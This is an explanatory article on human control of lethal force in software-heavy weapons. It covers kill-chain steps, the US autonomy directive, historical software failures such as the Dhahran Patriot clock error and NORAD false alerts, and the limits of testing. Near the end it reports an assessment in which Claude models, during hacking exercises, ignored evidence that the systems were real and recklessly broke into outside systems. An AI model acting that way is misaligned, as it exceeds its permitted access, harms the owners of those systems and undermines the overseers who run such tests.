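# Human control over lethal force in military systems with large, complex software

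## What does it mean for a person to control a weapon?

Human control over lethal force is the principle that a person should answer for each military attack and be able to prevent a wrong one. Modern warships, air-defence batteries and drone units use a great deal of software to combine sensor readings, label the objects they detect, propose which of them to attack and guide the missile. Usually, a person either has to approve the attack or watches and can stop it. Weapons that need neither have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, could detect and attack enemy radar transmitters by itself from the early 1990s. The United States has had a written policy on such weapons since 2012.

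Much of the current argument is about whether a person's approval amounts to control. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that it may not, because artificial intelligence is taking over more of the identification and recommendation of targets, which leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were not worried only about weapons that pick their own targets. Judging whether a person has control requires knowing what that person can see and do at each point in an attack.

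### The steps of an attack

Military staffs call the sequence from finding a target to checking the result a "kill chain". In their targeting doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) list five steps for targets that turn up at short notice: find, fix, track, target and engage. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a reference page on drone defence, adds a sixth step, assess. Sandboxx's *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries* defines "fix" as establishing the target's coordinates and "target" as choosing the weapon and the platform to launch it from.

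None of those names marks the moment when a person decides. A slightly different division is more useful for questions of control: detect, identify, select, decide, fire, assess.

A radar detects aircraft by their echoes, but it also receives echoes from birds, rain and hills. Software discards most of these echoes and joins the rest into tracks, each of which records one object's position and movement. Where several sensors cover the same area, sensor-fusion software matches their reports. It can wrongly merge two aircraft into one track or split one aircraft into two tracks.

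*Identify.* Software then labels each track, using its speed, height, route, camera image or radar signature. It also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that sends a coded query to an aircraft and treats a correct reply as a sign that the aircraft is friendly. A missing reply is much weaker evidence of hostility, because neither an enemy nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder (the radio that replies) will answer.

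*Select.* From the labelled tracks, software ranks the threats and matches each to an available weapon.

In the *decide* step, a person looks at a display and approves the attack, refuses it or lets it go ahead. Nearly everything this person knows about the target has come through the software used in earlier steps, and the display also runs on software and can have its own faults. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, reported in its fiscal year 2025 review that tests of the Aegis Weapon System, which US cruisers and destroyers carry, continued to show hardware reliability and software stability concerns with the display system and the main radar. The detailed report is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether those faults ever gave a crew wrong information.

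When a weapon is fired, software times the launch and steers the weapon. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when there may be nobody looking at what their seekers have detected.

In the assessment step, sensors and software estimate whether the shot destroyed the target. A wrong estimate can cause a needless second shot or leave a real threat flying.

The Aegis Combat System joins sensors, control elements and weapons in a single system that detects, tracks, engages and destroys threats in the air, on the surface and under water, according to DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*. By contrast, *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a typical strike by one small drone in Ukraine involves three to six people. Each drone that takes part has its own pilot, another person monitors the data on sensors and electronic warfare, an engineer prepares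 the payload, and a commander decides whether to attack. Even then, the commander may depend on data combined from many sources. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, takes in drone video, satellite data, acoustic sensor data and reports that civilians send through chatbots.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on these weapons commonly classify them by the person's place in the decision "loop". With a *human in the loop*, the weapon attacks a target only after a person approves that target. With a *human on the loop*, the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, the weapon attacks by itself and nobody can stop it, although a person chose to switch it on.

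The practical difference between having a human in the loop and having one on the loop is that, if the person does nothing, the weapon fires only in the second case.

US policy uses other words. The governing document is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), generally known as Directive 3000.09, which also imposes review and testing requirements. It has three categories that matter here:

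- An *autonomous weapon system* can, after someone has activated it, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon system belongs to that same class, but its design lets operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon has failed.
- A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is one whose designers intend it to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

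| Arrangement | What the person does | If the person does nothing | Nearest US category |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each target | No attack | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | Watches, and can stop an attack | The attack goes ahead | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Out of the loop | Activates the weapon | The attack goes ahead | Autonomous, without supervision |

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates the semi-autonomous category with "human in the loop", but the category is looser than the phrase suggests. An operator may select a whole group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, without approving each tank. A general class, such as every tank of a certain model, does not count as a group. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives a case that falls in between. A brigade sends a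 swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The directive leaves open whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

The semi-autonomous category also allows software to acquire, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target. The operator has to keep only the decision about which targets to engage. A program could therefore find an object, identify it and recommend attacking it, and the weapon would still count as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selected the target.

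A weapon's hardware does not determine its category either. The US company Anduril markets its Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm, as having an operator "on the loop". But according to Just Security, its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each potential target. Altius is therefore capable of supervised autonomy, but its users operate it with a human in the loop, and a change of procedure could move it to the other category.

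The US directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As the Congressional Research Service explains, that means broad human involvement in how, when, where and why a force uses the weapon. It does not mean manual control of each shot. The directive does not require an operator to always be in the loop, and it defines a class of weapons that engage without further action by an operator. US policy does not ban autonomous weapons. Public statements are often unclear about these rules. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a June 2026 statement that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities.

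Accounts of what is already in the field are also inconsistent. Ukrainian intelligence has described Russia's V2U drone as autonomous, and Just Security cites reports that it can carry out an entire attack without an operator. The CSIS analysts write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone, though Russia is closest. Later in the same paper, they write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems".

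The directive defines an *unintended engagement* as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including excessive collateral damage. A *failure* can come from coding errors, jamming, decoys, human error, bad interaction between person and machine, or a situation that nobody anticipated. The department defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The policy therefore accepts some risk of wrong attacks, which is unavoidable in any policy that permits shooting.

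### Why decision-support systems fall outside the directive

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or courses of action for a person to decide on. It can influence every attack a headquarters orders, but it carries no warhead and releases no weapon. The directive covers weapon systems and expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It therefore applies to a missile that picks between two ships but not to a program that gives a commander a list of fifty buildings.

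The CSIS analysts think this line is in the wrong place. The directive's test is whether a system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. They argue that, in practice, readers apply this test to the drone or missile but not to the software that assigns its targets. They would extend the definition to any software that, once activated, can select and engage targets by commanding weapons. This seems right for software that can send the order to fire. The extended definition does not obviously cover software that only proposes targets, since a person must still act before an attack happens. Whether that person controls anything then depends on the conditions they work under.

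In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued on June 5, 2026, the president gave the Secretary of War (the defense secretary's newer title) 90 days to update the directive. No updated version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 definitions still seem to be in force.

### Four conditions for effective control

The categories describe where a person stands. They do not establish that the person can prevent a wrong attack. For that, four conditions have to hold at once:

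1. The person **understands the situation**: what the object probably is, what evidence supports the label, and what the weapon is about to do.
2. The person **has time** to use that understanding before the attack becomes irreversible.
3. The person **has authority** to refuse or stop the attack.
4. The person **has a working means to stop it**, one whose effect reaches the weapon.

US policy touches on most of these, though they are not an official standard. The Department of Defense requires displays and controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Its definition of operator supervision implies a time limit, because the operator has to intervene before the damage occurs. Authority depends more on orders and rules of engagement than on the weapon's design.

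An invented case shows how the conditions work. A missile battery guards an airfield. Its radar detects a jet 60 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres per second. The battery has to hit any attacker at least 12 kilometres out, and the jet will cross that line in 160 seconds. The interceptor needs 15 seconds to fly there, and the software takes 25 seconds to form a track, label it and display it. That leaves the operator 120 seconds to decide. The screen shows a red symbol, the word "hostile" and a button marked "approve". The jet is a friendly one returning with a broken transponder.

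If all four conditions hold, the operator opens the details of the track and finds that the label is based mainly on a missing IFF reply. The operator calls the airfield and learns that one of its jets is overdue, so the operator refuses and the jet lands.

If the display instead shows only the label "hostile", the operator can't tell whether the system based it on a clear radar signature or on the lack of a transponder signal. The operator has two minutes but can't use them to check the label, and so lacks the understanding that control requires.

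If the jet instead flies low and hills hide it until it is 25 kilometres away, it reaches the 12-kilometre line in about 43 seconds, which leaves the operator about 3 seconds after the same deductions. Twelve objects arriving together at the original distance would also reduce the operator's time, to 10 seconds for each.

An operator can have enough time and good information but lack the authority to withhold approval. Standing orders might require the operator to approve every track labeled hostile unless headquarters grants an exception, and headquarters might take four minutes to answer. In that case, the operator's doubts would not affect the decision, even if they were well founded.

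Finally, the operator may approve, hear from the airfield ten seconds later and press "abort", but the interceptor accepts no commands in flight. Real weapons can have the same limit. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, operators chose the final targets. Just Security notes that the drones could adjust their flight even after losing the radio signal. That makes a drone hard to jam, but no order to stop can reach it while the link is down.

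In each of the bad versions, the "approve" button works, a person presses it, and the log records that a human authorised the attack. An inquiry that checked only for approval would find nothing wrong. The danger is real, since US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

Putting the operator on the loop would not repair these faults, but it would change what happens when time is short. With 3 seconds to spare, a battery that waits for approval may let a real cruise missile through. A battery that fires unless someone objects will probably stop the missile, but it will probably also shoot down the friendly jet. The case for supervised autonomy in air defence is that waiting for a person can also get people killed.

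### How much software is involved

An operator cannot make up for a poor display by knowing the program behind it. In 2021 Lockheed Martin, the developer of the Aegis Combat System, said in *Delivering the Digital Future of Aegis* that the system had 14 million lines of code. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 486 working days to read it all.

Published counts of the F-35 fighter's code differ widely. In the early 2010s, while the aircraft was still in development, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported an estimate of 24 million lines from Michael Sullivan of the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, and said this was roughly three times the figure for the older F-22. Gizmodo, drawing on the same agency's work, gave nearly 10 million lines on board the F-35 and 5 million for the F-22. The most likely explanation is that the larger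 F-35 figure includes software on the ground. Neither F-35 figure is a count of the code the aircraft runs today.

Code size roughly indicates how much material people had to write and must now check and maintain, and how little of it any one person can know. It is a poor measure of danger. A short routine that labels a contact "hostile" when it gets no IFF reply can matter more than a million lines of code for maintenance records, and a program may be long because programmers added checks. Code size is also a poor guide to components that rely on machine learning, because their behaviour depends mostly on numerical values computed from training data. A few hundred lines of code can run a model with billions of those values.

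## Why does large software behave in ways its builders did not expect?

Software does not wear out the way hardware does. A program on working hardware carries out the same instructions on its thousandth day as on its first, so when it goes wrong, the cause was usually there at delivery. The code may not do what the specification says, the specification may be mistaken or leave out a case that later comes up, or users may run the program in conditions its builders assumed would never occur. Such a fault can go unnoticed for years until some combination of circumstances sets it off.

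The usual engineering defences against breakdown work poorly for software. Engineers install a second pump because two pumps rarely break in the same hour, but two copies of one program, given the same inputs, make the same mistake at the same moment. *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, describes redundancy as of limited use for software. The odds of failure are also hard to calculate. For mechanical systems, engineers measure how often each part fails and combine the figures. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked on the safety of complex systems for about 40 years, objects in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019) that this method assumes random failures in parts that act independently, which is not how software fails.

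### Counting the possible states

A program's state is everything it holds that can affect what it does next, such as sensor readings, operator settings, messages waiting in a queue and the time on its clock. Ideally, testers would try every state, but they can't, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose an air-defence program records only five yes-or-no facts about each track: whether the object answered the IFF query, whether it is fast, whether it is approaching, whether the radar return is clear and whether anyone is jamming. Each track can then be in one of 2⁵ = 32 states. Two tracks together have 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible states, and each additional track multiplies the total by 32.

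| Tracks | Joint states | Time to try them all at 1,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | A fraction of a second |
| 4 | About 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 6 | About 1 billion | 12 days |
| 12 | About 1.15 billion billion | 37 million years |

Real tracks carry speeds and positions to many digits, so the true numbers are far larger. However, the table assumes that any track can affect how the program handles any other. If the program dealt with each track separately, 32 tests would cover all twelve, which is a large part of why programmers divide big systems into separate pieces. But the tracks in a real battery share radar time, a stock of interceptors and one display, so the separation is never complete, and the number of tests needed multiplies again wherever the pieces interact.

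Testers therefore try only a sample of the possible conditions. Deciding how large the sample must be to justify trusting a weapon is a separate statistical problem, but a sample of any size mostly covers conditions that somebody thought of.

### The clock error at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not engage the Scud. The best account of why is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by Congress's watchdog agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO).

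When the Patriot's radar detected an object that looked like a Scud, the software predicted where the object would be next and processed only the echoes from a limited area around that point, called the range gate. If the object appeared inside the gate, the system confirmed it as a Scud and kept tracking it. The prediction depended on the object's velocity and the time of the last radar detection, so an error in the time moved the gate.

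The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers (32, 33, 34 and so on). To use the count in the prediction, the software had to convert it to seconds, in effect multiplying it by one tenth. In binary, one tenth is 0.000110011001100…, which repeats forever, much as one third does in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the rest of the fraction was lost.

GAO does not state the loss per tick, but anyone can work it out from the figures. If one of the 24 bits holds the sign, 23 remain for the fraction, and the nearest value below one tenth is 838,860 ÷ 8,388,608, or about 0.0999999046. Each tick therefore came out about 0.000000095 seconds short. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3,600,000 times, and 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 is about 0.343 seconds. That matches GAO's own figure for the total:

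| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

According to officials at the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent or more. It reached that point after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100. (The distances in GAO's table imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second, which is faster than the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives for a Scud. At the slower speed the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still roughly four times the limit.)

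The same arithmetic would have been nearly harmless in the war engineers designed the Patriot to fight. They expected it to face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. After eight hours of running, the gate for a target at that speed would have shifted by about 18 metres. In the Gulf, the batteries stayed in place, ran for days and faced missiles two and a half times as fast. The shift grows with both running time and target speed, so the effects of the two changes multiplied.

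On February 11, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Project Office received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift in the gate after 8 hours. Officials thought Israel's long running times were unusual, but they corrected the software anyway and released the new version on February 16. They did not calculate from the data when a battery would become useless, although simple proportion gives 20 hours. On February 21 they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without saying how long that was. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

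In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding (2024) uses Dhahran to argue, as an alternative to older theories of military accidents, that many military software accidents begin in procurement, where contractors write programs with little contact with the people who will use them. He writes that specialists did not give the fix priority because they thought crews were unlikely to run the computer for so long. GAO's dates support the claim about what specialists expected better than the claim that the fix lacked priority. The correction took five days to write and ten to deliver, and the Army blamed the delivery time on arranging wartime transport. The vague warning was probably the more serious lapse, because an instruction to restart every few hours could have been sent by message, without new software.

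Developers also had little information about how the batteries behaved in the field. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders declined to attach external ones because they feared these might shut the system down. The drift was discovered before the attack only because Israeli commanders did use recorders.

The system at Dhahran could not track the Scud, so there was no engagement for anyone to approve. Closer supervision of each engagement would therefore not have helped the crew.

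### When every part meets its specification

At Dhahran one calculation was plainly at fault. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson is more concerned with accidents in which no individual part is broken. She calls these "system accidents" and traces them to interactions among components.

Leveson's argument depends on distinguishing reliability from safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification says, and a system is safe if it does not cause harm. She writes that the components "can be 100% reliable but the system can be unsafe". For example, a missile that never launches is useless but fairly safe, while one that always launches on command is reliable but dangerous if the wrong command can reach it.

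In one of her cases, Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles. As part of a planned test, a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody involved knew that the aircraft's software would substitute a better-placed missile if the chosen one was badly placed for the shot. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the aircraft fired a live missile instead. The pilot had followed instructions, and the substitution worked as designed.

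NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost because its software shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded during the descent, as expected, and the software treated that signal as a landing. Each part met its requirements, but nobody had written a requirement for the software to ignore the signal from unfolding.

Weapon control offers many openings for errors like these. In 2005 the US Missile Defense Agency examined its ballistic missile defence system, shortly before deployment, with a method that Leveson had developed. Analysts using the method start from a harmful outcome, here an unintended launch, and work back to the commands that could contribute to it. Since the real design is secret, the published version describes a fictional system. Its key command is "Fire Enable", which does not launch anything by itself but puts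 the launch station in a state where it will accept orders to fire. The analysts found several ways for the command to arrive when it should not:

- Operators could choose the rules by which the software marked old tracks as inactive. If they switched off every rule, no track would ever become inactive, and an accidental "Weapons Free" entry would send Fire Enable at once with no threat in the sky.
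- Operators regularly tested the system with simulated interceptors. When the launch station changed over to live ones, there was a short interval before the fire control computer learned of the change. A test command sent in that interval would go to real weapons.
- Fire Enable and its opposite, Fire Disable, travelled on different channels. If the software first judged an object to be a threat and then found it to be friendly, a delay on one channel could make the two commands arrive in reverse order. The launch station would end up enabled.

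The first two cases can happen without any part failing. The third can happen with or without a failure. It matters most for human control because the order to stop goes out in time and arrives, but has no effect.

Leveson says that losses today are as likely to come from design flaws as from failed components. Her essay supports this with cases rather than a count of accidents, and she has a stake in the method she recommends. One good case is enough to support the weaker claim that checking each part separately will miss some dangerous behaviour, and she gives several.

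Large software can still be trustworthy. Leveson herself cites the Space Shuttle's flight software, which was highly complex for its time and had very few errors in flight. She credits clear requirements before coding, thorough checking and NASA's direct control of the work. She sharply criticizes the fashion for building software first and discovering the requirements along the way, at least where lives are at stake. Ding draws almost the opposite lesson from military accidents. He argues that if operators can comment only during final testing, it is too late to change the basic design, so developers should work in short cycles and involve users throughout.

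Both of them blame faulty requirements, and there is evidence for this. An early-1990s GAO review of the Pentagon's mission-critical software found ill-defined and changing requirements, and test programmes that never tried the whole system together. The Patriot failure at Dhahran doesn't show which remedy is better. A stricter analysis might have set a limit on running time, but the analysts would have had to foresee a war quite unlike the one the Patriot's designers had in mind. Contact with users did reveal the drift, but the fix arrived late.

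### False warnings of nuclear attack

The missile warning system of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, had 84 computers and over 10 million software instructions, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Within seven months in 1979 and 1980, it sent false signs of a large Soviet attack on four days.

On November 9, 1979, simulated data entered the live warning system, and the same false attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. The press reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion. It says that software simulating an attack was running as a test of NORAD's computers,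 and its output crossed into the regular warning display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

Ding's account shows that small coincidences can contribute to such a failure. A circuit in a ground station failed briefly just as the training data went in. The last real block of messages was numbered 001, and the first block of training data happened to start at 002, so the numbering did not reveal that the source had changed. The simulation and the displays worked as intended, but the system had no barrier between training data and live data. NORAD later spent $16 million on a separate test site to provide one.

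In 1980, a small hardware fault looked like an attack because of how NORAD's messages were designed. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to other command posts to check that its lines were open. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the filler had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip in the communications equipment began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

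The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes the sequence of false warnings. On May 28, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and staff at the Pentagon's backup command centre briefly saw 9,000. The figures vanished too quickly for anyone to order an alert. Early on June 3, SAC's display showed 2 missiles and soon afterwards 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its crews to their aircraft to start engines. Six minutes after the first false reading, the display showed another 2,020. The Pentagon's screens stayed normal for 12 minutes and then showed 200 as well. NORAD's own screens showed no missiles because they got their data by another route, and its staff could not see what they were sending to everyone else. The alert lasted about half an hour. Technicians then changed the software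 to catch a repeat of the error, but the change did not stop it from recurring on June 6, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

GAO attributed the June alerts to insufficient software checks on outgoing warnings. NORAD added such checks, gave its staff a display of what they were transmitting, and changed the filler to an ordinary test message that could not resemble an attack. The last change would have made the broken chip harmless even if nobody had found it.

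Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been nowhere near launching a nuclear war, because trained people had judged the data correctly. That seems right, because the officers had separate evidence to check against the computer's message. The satellites and some of the radars sent data straight to the command posts, and those readings showed no missiles. The reported numbers also followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. An air-defence operator whose only evidence is a label produced by the same software has no separate evidence to check it against. The senators also asked whether the crews, busy hunting for the source of the bad data, would have coped if a real attack had followed, but they could not answer.

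### Components that learn from examples

In all these cases investigators could at least compare what the software did with what someone had meant it to do. Machine learning makes that comparison much harder. To build a program that recognises tanks in video, engineers collect labelled images and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's numerical values until its answers mostly match the labels. The engineers choose the images, the model's structure and the scoring method, but they do not write the rule the program uses to tell a tank from a tractor, and often nobody can state that rule afterwards.

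A requirement such as "identify 95 percent of tanks" doesn't specify which 5 percent the program may miss, or what it should do with a vehicle unlike any in the training images. If most of the tanks in those images stood on bare earth, the program may have learned partly to recognise bare earth. It would then do well on test images from the same collection but badly in a town.

A test score also depends on the mix of conditions in the test. For example, a hypothetical classifier might label 99 percent of vehicles correctly in summer and 70 percent in snow. If 95 percent of the test images show summer scenes and the rest show snow, its overall score is 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 70, or about 97.6 percent. In a campaign fought in snow, a commander who relied on that score would expect about 24 wrong labels per 1,000 vehicles and get 300. The program may give no warning, because classifiers often attach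 high confidence to wrong answers on unfamiliar images. As with the Patriot, the assumed conditions have changed, but here nobody wrote the assumption down, and the developers may not know they made it.

Army engineers traced the Patriot's drift to one conversion and corrected it, but a learned classifier has no single line to correct. If its developers add snowy images and retrain it, its answers on other images may change, so they have to repeat the earlier tests.

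In 2019, Leveson concluded that AI should not be used in nuclear command systems because nobody could adequately assure its behaviour. AI has since become far more capable, but that doesn't supply the missing specification. Her rule is practical for nuclear command, where simple hardware can do much of the critical work. It would be harder to apply to recognising vehicles from a drone, because hand-written rules for that task have generally performed worse than learned ones. Learned components also don't remove the older risks. Ding points out that military AI will still be software, with the same contractors, interfaces and clocks around it.

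In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Anthropic found that the models had, to varying degrees, ignored or misread evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Its pre-release testing had not led the company to expect misalignment this severe.

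These were language models working for 10 hours or more on instructions to attack a computer, without the safeguards of the released products. The incidents therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a missile's seeker would mistake a bus for a launcher. They are more relevant to AI agents that might plan or carry out military operations over a network, where a wrong belief about whether an exercise is real could have similar results. Anthropic searched the worst model's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single root cause. It concluded that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. NORAD adopted much the same remedy after 1979.

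## Can testing show that weapon software is safe enough?

Tests that resemble real use can show that a program fails no more than about once in 10,000 uses, but not that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program has an unknown probability *p* of failing in any one trial. Suppose also that the trials are independent and that the testers draw them from the same mix of situations in which the weapon will be used. The program then passes one trial with probability 1 − *p* and all *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

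Testers who have seen *n* trials and no failures can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean run became implausible. By convention they draw the line at 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. ("95 percent confidence" means that if the true rate were 3/*n* or higher, a clean run this long would turn up at most one time in 20.)

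| Failure rate to rule out | Testing needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 trials |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 trials |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |

A single failure increases the number of trials needed. One failure in 300 trials supports only a claim that the failure rate is below about 1.6 percent. Testers would need roughly 474 trials, with only that one failure, to support a claim of 1 percent.

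Even 300 live firings are usually too expensive, since a modern Patriot interceptor costs around $4 million. Simulated engagements are cheap enough that running 30,000 is realistic. Whether an error rate of 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on how many decisions the program makes. A battery that labels 2,000 friendly tracks a day at that error rate will misidentify about six friendly aircraft as hostile every month.

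The billion-hour figure matters for faults that could occur at any time while a weapon is on standby. A thousand launchers on standby all year accumulate about 8.8 million hours. If the software caused one unintended launch per million hours, there would be nearly nine a year, compared with about one a century at a rate of one per billion hours.

### What no feasible test can reach

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement typical of aircraft controls, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. A single copy of a program that reliable would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Butler and Finelli examined the ways to avoid such long tests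 and rejected each of them.

Engineers often hope to do better by tracking how reliability improves as they remove bugs and extending the curve. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98 percent of inputs to under 0.1 percent after six corrections. According to the fitted curve, the program would meet the requirement after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing. The prediction also assumes that the curve holds beyond the range of the data.

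Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives inputs only rarely, testers can feed it years' worth of inputs in a short time. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the million years of testing fall to 1.3. They set this exception aside because flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, but it is relevant to some weapon software. An air-defence program runs continuously but makes engagement decisions only occasionally, so a simulator can put it through a million of them. The simulated aircraft, jamming and decoys must then resemble the real ones, and somebody has to determine the right answer for each case.

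Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, came to much the same conclusion by a different argument. They reason that if an assessor starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing is only about one half. A good record therefore supports confidence over a future about as long as the record. They add that the requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the state of the art, and that the obstacle is more often showing that a program meets them than writing one that does.

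### Programs that fail together

If one program cannot be shown to be reliable enough, three used together might be. Separate teams write three versions from one specification, and the system acts on the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two will fail on the same input about three times in a trillion. That rate would solve the problem, but it depends on the failures being independent.

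Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). (Leveson is the MIT engineer whose work on system accidents came up earlier.) The task happened to be a small weapon program that read simulated radar echoes, decided whether they came from a threat and, if so, gave the signal to launch an interceptor. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a version separately, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on the same million test cases.

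Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But on 1,255 of the million cases, at least two programs failed together. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed together.

The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form at one of the points. If they do, the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which engineers had already used and corrected in an earlier study. Some parts of a problem seem to be harder than others, and people working separately make mistakes in the same parts.

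Advocates of the method attacked the experiment, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. The experiment covered only one application, and its programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines. The researchers wrote that several versions might still be worth having, but that nobody should calculate the benefit by assuming that the versions fail independently.

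*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers, and its results support both points. The researchers gave the same specification to AI coding agents from several companies and accepted 48 of the 69 programs. They found 429 coincident failures, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs, in different languages and from different companies' models, made the same geometrical error, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million cases, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group 419 times.

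Voting among versions of a program reduces failures, but it cannot prove that a system is extremely safe. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would rate the system hundreds of times safer than it was.

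### When the program or the war changes

The rule of three applies to trials of one program under one mix of conditions. Correcting the code produces a different program, so strictly speaking the count goes back to zero. In practice, engineers can still count some of the earlier tests if they show that a change cannot affect the rest of the system, which is easier if they built it in separate pieces. Rerunning the old tests can catch new mistakes in old functions, but those tests are no longer a fresh sample because programmers have already fixed the mistakes they revealed. Frequent updates therefore require frequent retesting, and the Pentagon cut its testing office in 2025.

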